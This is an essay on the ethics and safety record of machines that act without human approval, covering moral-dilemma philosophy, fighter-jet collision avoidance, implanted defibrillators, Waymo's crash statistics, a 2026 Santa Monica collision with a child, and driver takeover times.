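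Two requirements can conflict without creating a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives Plato's example of a man who borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind. The man ought to return what he borrowed, but preventing harm matters more, so he keeps the weapon and does nothing wrong. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. An autonomous car that ranked its principles by seriousness could handle a conflict like Plato's but not one like Sophie's, because her duties to her two children come from the same principle.

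The cyclist example could be either kind of case. If the duty not to endanger bystanders outweighs the cyclist's claim to safety, braking is simply right. If neither outweighs the other, the car wrongs someone whatever it does.

### Williams, Marcus and regret

Bernard Williams argued in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency* that such conflicts are real, comparing them with conflicts of belief and of desire. Danaher illustrates the comparison in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If you believe you got married on a Friday, and a calendar shows that the date was a Saturday, the old belief disappears. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, choosing Aruba doesn't stop you wanting New York. Williams thought moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will go on feeling that she owed something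 to the other.

One argument for strict dilemmas starts from Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother, who depended on him. The argument is that guilt would be appropriate whichever he chose, and guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so he would do wrong either way.

Opponents reply that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain, but she has no reason to feel guilty, because she did the right thing. To know whether the student should feel guilt or only regret, we would first need to know whether he did wrong. The objection seems to defeat the argument, but it doesn't show that dilemmas are impossible.

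Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that dilemmas don't make morality contradict itself, because a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could always obey all of them. "Never enter the oncoming lane" and "never hit a person" pass this test, since we can imagine a world where nobody falls in front of a car. But passing it doesn't guarantee that an autonomous car can always obey both rules, because a logical guarantee has to cover every situation the car might meet in the actual world.

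### "Ought" implies "can"

The most discussed argument against strict dilemmas relies on the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Applied to the doctor, it goes like this:

1. She ought to save the first patient.
2. She ought to save the second patient.
3. She can't save both.
4. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
5. So she ought to save both.
6. But if she ought to do something, she can do it.
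7. So it is not true that she ought to save both, which contradicts step 5.

Those who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist reject the first two steps and say instead that she ought to save one patient or the other. This is a natural view of rescues, since few people think that a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people does wrong whichever one she saves.

Williams gave up step 4 instead. He thought that people in a conflict believe they ought to do each thing, but not that they ought to do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, objects that we need step 4 for ordinary reasoning. If a pacifist must either fight or do alternative service, and must not fight, he must do alternative service. A logician can't derive that conclusion without some version of step 4. A car's software would also need it to derive that the car must pull onto the hard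 shoulder if it must either do that or stop in its lane, and must not stop in its lane. Beirlaen proposes combining two duties only when it is possible to fulfil both.

This repair removes the contradiction but may leave the car without usable instructions. Suppose the car has a duty to each person outside it to keep that person's risk at 0.05 or below. Braking fulfils its duties to the oncoming driver and the pedestrian, swerving into the oncoming lane fulfils its duties to the cyclist and the pedestrian, and mounting the pavement fulfils its duties to the cyclist and the driver. Since the car can fulfil any two of these duties together, Beirlaen's rule combines each pair. The car then ought to brake, ought to swerve and ought to mount the pavement, though it can do only one.

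The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends a different argument to opponents of dilemmas, which doesn't need step 4. It assumes that no act is both required and forbidden, and that if an act is required, so is anything that must be true if the act is done. The doctor is required to save each patient, but if she saves the first, she doesn't save the second. So she is both required and forbidden to save the second, which the first assumption rules out. Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the second assumption, and they have a reason that doesn't depend on dilemmas. You may be required to help the victim of a robbery, which you can't do unless there has been a robbery, but nobody thinks the robbery was required.

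Neither side has a decisive proof. The reply that the agent ought to do one thing or the other works well for rescues, but it is less convincing when every option harms someone. The car faces this harder case because it may hit the cyclist even if it brakes.

### What the dispute does to a guarantee

Suppose 2 in every 100 crisis choices are ones that defenders would call strict dilemmas. A perfect machine makes no mistakes, while a competent human makes mistakes in 10 of the other 98 and chooses as well as possible in those 2. The two views then allow different guarantees that each choice will be permissible:

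| Guarantee | If strict dilemmas exist | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Impossible, unless it excludes dilemmas | Possible in principle |
| Probabilistic | The failure rate can't fall below 2% | The failure rate could be zero |
| Comparative | Possible: 2% against the human's 12% | Possible: 0% against the human's 10% |

The dispute hardly affects the other two senses of "morally satisfactory". An option can be the best available even if it is wrong, as when Sophie saves one child rather than losing both. A competent human would face the same dilemma as the machine and could do no better than the best option.

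A carmaker that believes strict dilemmas exist might be tempted to call every embarrassing crash a dilemma. Investigators would then need to check whether the car had an acceptable option, and a record of the options its software evaluated would help.

### What people still owe afterwards

A moral remainder is whatever people still owe or regret after taking the best option in a dilemma. People who deny that strict dilemmas exist can still accept something similar. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that someone who breaks a minor promise to help a person in need does no wrong, but should still make it up to the person they promised. Similarly, the maker of an autonomous car might owe something to a pedestrian whom the car injured by mounting the pavement, even if that was the right choice.

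A 2020 report for the European Commission, which Danaher summarises, distinguishes three things that may be missing after a machine hurts someone: a person to give a public account, a person to blame, and a person to pay. One can be missing when the others are not. The car's records could supply part of the account by showing that mounting the pavement had the lowest total risk. But the pedestrian could fairly ask who decided to minimise total risk and why the car was allowed to mount pavements. The owner probably can't tell her, since owners don't normally decide how the car weighs risks, but the manufacturer or regulator can if they kept a record of their reasons.

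Compensation is easier because it doesn't require blame. Danaher suggests that social insurance funds could pay victims without holding any individual liable. This would spare the pedestrian a long court case, but a carmaker that never pays for injuries has less reason to prevent them. Charging each carmaker according to its crash record would restore some of that incentive. Money also can't make up for everything. Lisa Tessman, who defends strict dilemmas, thinks some violations cause a loss that no benefit can counterbalance.

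An apology is the hardest to supply. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a careful driver called Bill kills a seven-year-old boy who skids under his car on a sledge. Bill did nothing wrong, but it would be strange and rather chilling if he told the boy's parents that he owed them no apology. The occupant of a self-driving car in the same accident might feel much as Bill does, although he wasn't driving. The car could display "I'm sorry", but the words would mean little if Sparrow is right that machines can't feel remorse.

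The dispute about dilemmas affects what an executive could say when apologising on the manufacturer's behalf. If the car wronged the pedestrian, the company should admit that, but if the car did the right thing, the company can only express regret, because it would want its cars to do the same again. The pedestrian may find an expression of regret unsatisfying.

### Sparing people the choice

Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. We can persuade ourselves that they aren't tragic, which is comforting until the illusion breaks down. We can take responsibility, which may bring lasting guilt and unfair blame. Or we can delegate the choice, but this usually moves the distress to someone else. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so users don't have to.

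Machines feel no distress, so delegating to them could relieve one person without burdening another. But the relief depends on accepting that no human is responsible for how the machine resolved the conflict. Danaher limits this argument to tragic choices and to machines we have good reason to think reliable.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a choice remain fully responsible for it. If hospital managers would be answerable for dividing a budget between treatments, letting a machine divide it doesn't seem to excuse them. Danaher compares the managers to two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field. The farmers' decision to ask can be blameless even if the division isn't. He adds that blaming people for a tragic choice is often unfair, whether or not they delegated it. His argument about blame is persuasive, but the managers may still owe patients an explanation.

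Other critics worry about "agency laundering", in which people use a machine to hide their own part in a harm. They cite Facebook, which denied that it had been responsible for antisemitic advertising that its algorithms had made possible. Danaher wants an open discussion of whether a choice really is tragic before anyone delegates it. This might work for a hospital budget, but it is harder for a car, because a choice that is tragic in the last second before a crash can be the result of bad planning ten seconds earlier.

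Delegation could also increase the burden, because programmers have to make trade-offs explicit. Researchers who studied COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, found that it is impossible to satisfy several reasonable measures of fairness at once. A programmer may have to write down which measure to sacrifice, while a judge can leave this vague. Danaher replies that designers could sometimes deliberately leave the trade-off opaque. This is the least attractive part of his argument, because it would protect the designers' peace of mind by denying the injured pedestrian an explanation.

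His argument also doesn't fit cars very well. A driver with one second to react hardly deliberates, so delegating the choice to the car can't spare her much deliberation, though it may spare her some guilt. The engineers who set the car's weights take on a new burden for every car in the fleet.

### Choosing a theory without knowing which is right

The engineers also have to decide which moral theory the weights should follow. Suppose a designer has 40 per cent confidence in the rule against endangering new people, 30 per cent in minimising total risk, and 30 per cent in protecting the worst-off person. She could use the theory she trusts most, in which case the car brakes.

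That ignores her 60 per cent confidence in theories that rank braking last. Another method is to score each option under each theory, multiply each score by her confidence in that theory, and add up the results for each option. Philosophers call this maximising expected choice-worthiness. In the table, each theory's best option scores 1, its worst scores 0, and the others are scored proportionally in between.

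| Theory | Confidence | A: brake | B: oncoming lane | C: pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new people in danger | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest total risk | 30% | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Lowest risk to worst-off person | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Weighted total | | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The car now swerves into the oncoming lane. But this result depends on giving every theory the same scale from 0 to 1. Someone who believes in the rule might say that breaking it is far more serious than a few hundredths of extra risk. If the designer makes the rule's scale more than a quarter longer, the car brakes again, and she can't work out the right length from any theory. Danaher notes that someone who adopts a method like this can still wonder whether it was the correct one.

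The designer could also draw lots. Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky, whose work Danaher discusses, defend lotteries when the claims on each side seem equally strong and time is short. For example, three sailors on a raft that can carry only two might draw lots to decide who goes overboard.

Drawing lots between all three of the car's options is a poor idea. Before the draw, the cyclist's risk would be about 0.17 and the total risk 0.36, whereas swerving into the oncoming lane has a lower total (0.35) and exposes nobody to more than 0.15. Tossing a coin between the oncoming lane and the pavement works much better:

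- Cyclist: 0.05
- Occupant: 0.085
- Oncoming driver: 0.075
- Pedestrian: 0.125

The total is 0.335, and before the toss nobody's risk is above 0.125. Both figures are lower than if the car always chose the oncoming lane. But a coin toss makes the car unpredictable to other road users, and the injured pedestrian may not feel better when she learns that a random number put the car on the pavement.

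None of these methods determines who has the authority to choose. Danaher draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that authorities serve people by resolving conflicts those people can't settle themselves. An arbitrator who only told the two farmers to divide their field fairly would have failed, because they disagreed about what was fair. By this standard, Germany's traffic act only partly succeeds, because it leaves carmakers to decide which way a car should steer.

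A legislature has a better claim to settle the rest than a manufacturer does, because pedestrians can vote but never agreed to the car's terms of sale. The legislature's decision could still be morally wrong. But people who disagree about ethics have to share the road, and they can argue about a public rule and change it.

### Staying out of dilemmas

Marcus thought that principles which sometimes conflict can still guide people if they include a second-order principle. In Greenspan's (1983) account of Marcus's view, this principle requires people to avoid situations in which their duties conflict. For example, before making two promises, a person should check that she can keep both.

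For the car, this depends mostly on speed, distance and maintenance. Suppose the cyclist falls 12 metres ahead and the car takes 0.2 seconds to react. The table shows how far the car travels before it stops, if it decelerates at 7 metres per second squared with good tyres and 5 with worn ones.

| Speed | Good tyres | Worn tyres |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.6 m | 8.6 m |
| 40 km/h | 11.0 m | 14.6 m |
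| 50 km/h | 16.6 m | 22.1 m |

At 40 km/h with good tyres, the car stops a metre short of the cyclist, so it doesn't have to hit either her or the pedestrian. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h for 100 metres while a cyclist is ahead adds about 1.8 seconds to the trip. Someone who cares about total risk can accept that small delay as readily as someone who wants to protect bystanders.

The principle of avoiding dilemmas can't be absolute, because a car could avoid every possible dilemma only by never driving. The principle can also conflict with other duties, since an ambulance that always passed cyclists very slowly might arrive too late. Prevention sometimes fails even when the car's makers were careful.

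Philosophers disagree about what follows when someone's own wrongdoing creates a dilemma. Alan Donagan thought such cases reveal no deep flaw in a moral theory, because the person should have followed the theory earlier. Thomas Hill replied that morality still requires people to act rightly from that point on. Hill's view is more useful for engineers. The operator is to blame for the danger if it neglected the tyres, but the car should still choose the least bad option for the cyclist.

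Many discussions of driverless cars use cases like the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which, for example, a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. De Freitas and colleagues, in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), argue that real cars will very rarely face such cases, and couldn't reliably recognise them or carry out the preferred manoeuvre if they did. Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), would rather study mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view. Nyholm and Smids (2016) contrast trolley cases, in which one person knows exactly what will happen, with car design, in which many people make decisions in advance under uncertainty.

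Keeling argues in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020) that trolley cases can help identify the principles by which a car should distribute harm, even if no car ever meets one. This is plausible because cars distribute small risks all the time. Suppose that giving cyclists an extra 30 centimetres when overtaking lowers a cyclist's risk of serious injury by 2 in 100 million and raises an oncoming driver's by 1 in 100 million. Over a billion overtakings, a fleet that did this would seriously injure about 20 fewer cyclists and 10 more drivers. The fleet's designers would have chosen between the two groups even though none of its cars had faced a trolley case.

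The critics seem right, however, that tests should focus on ordinary driving rather than trolley cases. A car that makes the approved choice in every trolley case but drives too fast past parked vans will hurt more people than one that slows down but has no rule for trolley cases. Designers need a principle for distributing risk, but they will usually apply it when they set the car's speed and position, well before an emergency.

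## The record of systems that act without asking a human

Some machines have acted alone in emergencies for years, so people can count how often they helped and how often they intervened unnecessarily. Fighter jets and implanted heart devices face a fairly easy moral task because they don't have to choose between victims. Driverless taxis share the road with people they could hurt, and their record is harder to interpret.

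### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

In a hard turn, blood drains from a fighter pilot's brain, and the pilot can pass out. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn of more than 8 g (eight times normal gravity). The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor radioed him and got no response. With less than four seconds left before impact, the jet rolled upright and climbed by itself.

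The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken over. It works in four steps:

1. It predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain.
2. If the jet is likely to crash, it prompts the pilot to pull away.
3. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
4. Once the jet is on a safe path, it hands control back.

The pilot can override it, which puts a human on the loop, though an unconscious pilot supervises nothing.

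The designers of a system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground gave it three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, such as pushing the jet beyond its limits; do not interfere with what the pilot is trying to do; and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly low and in close formation on purpose, and a needless climb could be dangerous. The system therefore waits until almost no competent pilot would still be heading for the ground. According to Air Force Magazine, its first save came split seconds before impact, during a steep strafing attack.

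Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, which may be an older count. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three single-seat F-22s, which probably brings the total to about 16 pilots.

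The system probably saved these people, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little other chance of survival. Two of them came round during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft, Popular Science reports, but the system had already started the climb. The count isn't a success rate, because it leaves out the times when the system should have acted and didn't. The flight tests come closer to giving one, with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. If real emergencies resemble the tests, that puts the failure rate below about 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

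The system worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data, which delayed the system by years. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so it couldn't give accident rates. When he added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots had reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

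### Shocks from inside the chest

An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and treats a dangerously fast rhythm with a burst of rapid pacing or an electric shock. No one can approve each treatment, because the patient may be about to faint and the doctor is somewhere else. Instead, the doctor sets in advance the heart rate at which the device reacts and how long it waits.

The device can fail to treat a deadly rhythm, or it can shock a heart that is beating fast for a less dangerous reason, such as exercise or a disturbance in the upper chambers. A needless shock is painful, and the patient is usually awake for it.

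Implanted defibrillators prevent many deaths but also give many unneeded shocks. In SCD-HeFT, a trial of people with heart failure that Gust Bardy and colleagues reported in 2005, 22 per cent of the patients assigned a defibrillator died over roughly four years, compared with 29 per cent of those given a placebo. Jeanne Poole and colleagues later examined shocks among 811 of the defibrillator patients. About 22 per cent had at least one shock for a dangerous rhythm, about 17 per cent had at least one they didn't need, and some had both.

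So a device can save lives overall even though many of its individual decisions are wrong, but most of these errors can be avoided. In the MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, Arthur Moss and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings. The conventional setting began treatment at 170 beats per minute after a wait of 2.5 seconds. The second treated only rates of 200 or more, and the third waited longer, for example a full minute at rates between 170 and 199. Over an average of 1.4 years, 20 per cent of patients on the conventional setting received some needless treatment, compared with 4 per cent on the second and 5 per cent on the third.

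Deaths fell too, from 7 per cent on the conventional setting to 3 per cent on the one that ignored slower rhythms. The third setting had 5 per cent, and its difference from the conventional setting could be chance. The devices set to intervene less readily did better on both counts, which is some support for ranking "do not interfere" as highly as the designers of Auto GCAS did. The results also mean that a machine's record depends on its settings, so a doctor who changes them can't assume that the old record still applies.

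### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest record for a machine operating among the public comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five US areas with no human driver in the car. It compares its crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

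| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The bottom row shows the largest percentage reduction, but it is based on the fewest crashes. Waymo had about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With a count that small, luck alone could easily have made it one or eight, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

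The benchmark takes some work to build:

1. Analysts take police crash records and total miles driven for the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A Waymo car that hit somebody else's car after 100 miles would have the same record as either of them.
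3. They raise the human injury figure, because people don't report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police.
4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes.

Without the correction in the third step, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't include this correction, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

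Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends a lot on the city. Its injury rate is 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, while the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix, mostly because the human benchmarks differ. Some of that difference surely reflects how dangerous driving is in each city, but Waymo acknowledges that drivers may also report crashes more often in some places than in others.

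Empty trips, which leave fewer people in Waymo's cars to get hurt, can't explain much of the result, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 per cent.

### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo's analysis excludes freeways, where the company has limited mileage, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow. According to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 because its software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. NHTSA also recorded a recall a month earlier of cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. A low crash rate on city streets is not evidence that the cars are safe from either fault.

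The improvement is also uneven. Compared with the benchmark, Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 93 per cent fewer with pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer with cyclists, but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes (88 against an expected 169). Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the benchmark's. Perhaps good driving does least to prevent these crashes, because a car can't do much about an inattentive driver behind it. But a car that brakes abruptly for harmless objects would also have more of them, and the totals don't separate the two causes.

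Most of the analysis comes from Waymo itself. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found statistically significant reductions in injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes over the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo did not do significantly worse than the human benchmarks in any type of crash. Peer reviewers check a study's method but seldom collect the data again. Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, notes that critics want more independent evaluations and that the cars travel only on roads the company has already mapped.

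Outsiders can partly check Waymo's safety figures. Federal rules require the company to report its crashes, and it publishes the files behind its calculations, so independent statisticians could redo them. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25 million miles, it found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent car models. The similar result from a different kind of data is reassuring, but Waymo took part in the study, so it isn't fully independent either.

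The most important limit is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people who have been awake all night. Waymo would like to compare itself with unimpaired drivers too, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. To match Waymo on injuries, careful drivers would have to crash 82 per cent less often than average. I doubt many people would guess that the gap is so large, but a guess can't replace the missing data. For front-to-rear crashes, a gap of 48 per cent would be enough.

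### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger by an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and drove on empty, heading north along 24th Street. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the collision that followed. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph but struck her with its front right corner.

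The girl hit by the Waymo robotaxi fell, then got up and walked to the kerb. A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to pull over. The girl reported minor injuries and didn't need to go to hospital. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* adds that, according to police, she had entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty.

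Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that the company also cited a "peer-reviewed model" in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if both figures are right, the car's quick braking may have spared her a much worse injury. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no speed at impact.

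### The attentive driver

Waymo calls its modelled human driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", meaning sober and already looking in the right direction. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the model's response times come from real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. The modelled driver responds faster when a situation becomes clearly dangerous more quickly. For example, it responds faster to a child stepping out a few feet away than to a car ahead slowing gradually. Engineers can make the standard stricter by shortening all the response times, which is roughly like choosing a driver with better reflexes than most.

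NIEON is a more demanding standard than the ordinary driver because it never crashes without reacting. In one of the scenarios that *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) tries to reproduce, about one in ten human participants crashed without noticeably reacting, possibly because they were distracted.

In the Santa Monica comparison, the whole difference between the two impacts could come from the car braking about a quarter of a second earlier than the human. If both brake at 0.8 g and the car takes 0.2 seconds to react, the car must have had about 15.5 feet in which to react and brake before it hit the girl at 6 mph. A human with the same distance who hits her at 14 mph must have started braking about 0.27 seconds later than the car.

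The model gives the human the same approach speed as the car, however. The results change a lot if the approach speed does:

| Speed when the girl appears | Impact speed, car | Impact speed, attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 10 mph |
| 12 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

The 0.8 g and 0.2 seconds are assumptions, and a slower vehicle would also have reached her slightly later, but other plausible values give much the same pattern. An attentive human driving past the queue at 12 mph wouldn't have touched her, even with slower reflexes.

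Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, raised this objection without using calculations. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports his view that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted earlier to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken a different route, and so would never have needed a panic stop. He points out that older drivers have much better safety records than young drivers, despite slower reflexes. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the road safety regulator, wanted Waymo to release the video so people could see what the child was doing before emerging.

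William Riggs, an academic who studies driverless cars, defended the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said Waymo's cars, unlike many people, keep to the speed limit in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. The car may have driven better than most parents at that school but still worse than a careful one.

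### Was 17 mph too fast?

The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation five days after the crash. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of children. That includes how the car drove in the half minute before the emergency as much as how it braked.

The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph stretch. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, since a car at a steady 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. But this car had recently turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating, so it could have stayed within the limit until it left the 15 mph stretch. At a gentle 0.1 g, it would need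 about 21 feet to go from 15 to 17 mph, and braking hard to 6 mph would take about 11 more. With 5 feet for its reaction, the total is about 37 feet. The car's speed log would show whether it was speeding, but until investigators publish that information, the question remains open.

Newton also writes that the NTSB found no evidence of speeding or recklessness, but the agency's preliminary account reaches no such conclusion. In it, the NTSB says that it is still investigating all aspects of the crash and has not yet determined the probable cause.

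Later documents add little. NHTSA asked Waymo in detail how its cars set their speed in school zones and how they recognise children, alone or in groups, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (November 2026) reported no findings from the Santa Monica investigation, which it mentioned alongside a newer one about school buses.

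### The competent and careful driver

British law calls the driver Koopman has in mind "a competent and careful driver". Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of such a driver, and dangerously if it falls far below that. The standard doesn't vary with the individual. In *Nettleship v Weston*, a civil case from 1971, the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of an experienced one, even though she was doing her best.

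Whether a driver is careless doesn't depend on how the average driver behaves. If every driver in a town speeds past the school, they are all careless, and so is a newcomer who speeds slightly less. Waymo's benchmark, by contrast, gets easier to beat as the local drivers get worse.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends the standard to machines. It requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. These must aim to ensure that the vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes roads in Great Britain safer. Waymo's figures are good evidence that something like the second aim has been met in its own cities. They are weaker evidence that the first has been met, because nobody has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash.

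Engineers need the "competent and careful" standard in a form they can test, such as a reaction time. The guidance in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping includes a model driver who starts to brake 0.75 seconds after perceiving a risk. That is reasonable for its main purpose, which is deciding whether a car on a motorway could have avoided another one that cut in front of it. But it tests only competence. A careful driver who sees a line of cars outside a school expects a child to run out from between them and slows down before one appears. Slowing down early fulfils the duty to stay out of dilemmas that Marcus derived from her second-order principle, but a test that begins when the child appears can't show whether the driver did so.

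### From a crash rate to a single choice

Waymo's record supports a comparative guarantee that, on the streets it has driven, its cars injure people much less often than local drivers do. This is a stronger result than any theorem or simulation has given for a driverless car, because the record includes driving with wet leaves, faulty sensors and children who run. The guarantee still depends on how closely future driving resembles past driving. The 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software, and a new version could be worse at something the old ones did well.

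The crash rate is almost no help in judging whether a particular choice was right. Over the whole period, Waymo had about 182 injury crashes, compared with the benchmark's prediction of about 1,023, a reduction of 82 per cent. If its cars had hit ten more children because they drove too fast past schools, a fault any parent would call unacceptable, the total would have risen to 192 and the reduction would have fallen only to 81 per cent.

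A car can also choose as well as anyone could and still injure somebody, because even a small risk sometimes leads to harm. If investigators treated every injury as proof of a bad choice, they would fault the car in the cyclist example whichever way it steered.

A crash rate also mixes the choices made in an emergency with everything that prevents emergencies. Eliminating drunk driving and texting at the wheel would by itself lower the crash rate of Waymo's cars, even if they chose badly in the last second before a collision. The cars had nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65. This shows that they are good at avoiding cyclists, but not how they divide the danger between people when someone has already fallen in front of them. An F-16 that pulls up before hitting a mountain raises no such doubt, because nobody had a moral claim that required the jet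 to keep diving.

Investigators judging the car's choice in Santa Monica need to know what it had detected, how fast it was going as it passed the school and what other paths it evaluated. NHTSA has asked Waymo for the 30 seconds of video before the impact, along with the paths the car planned and its predictions of where other people would go. For most of those 30 seconds, the girl was not yet in view and the car still had plenty of time to slow down.

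## What experiments show about putting a human in the loop

The Waymo car in Santa Monica braked without human approval. Many people would feel safer if a human had to approve a machine's choice in a crisis, or could at least overrule it. That person can help only if she notices the alert, understands the situation, judges what to do, and acts, all in time. If each of these four steps goes right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, she completes all four only about 66 per cent of the time.

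### How long it takes to take over

Some cars drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle, and then ask the driver to take over. Researchers have timed this handover so often that it is probably the best-measured form of human supervision. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after the car gave an alert or a hazard appeared.

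A car at 50 km/h travels about 38 metres in the 2.72 seconds the average driver takes to act. If the driver then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels another 14 metres before it stops.

| Situation | Average takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Distance to a complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 2.72 s | 38 m | 52 m |
| Urgent situations | 2.25 s | 31 m | 45 m |
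| Driver holding a device | 3.61 s | 50 m | 64 m |

If the cyclist falls 12 metres ahead and the car only sounds an alarm, the car reaches her in less than 0.9 seconds. The average driver takes control 26 metres past the point where she fell.

A driver's first real emergency might go worse than this. In the experiments that tested people twice, they were about a second faster the second time, and few drivers get to practise for a real emergency. Almost all the studies also used simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody. But *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites records of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. Those were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road. Even they would have travelled 16 metres before acting, which is too far to avoid hitting the cyclist.

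Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In one simulator experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers in moderate traffic took 3.32 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44. If their times followed the lopsided curve typical of reaction times, about one driver in nine needed more than five seconds.

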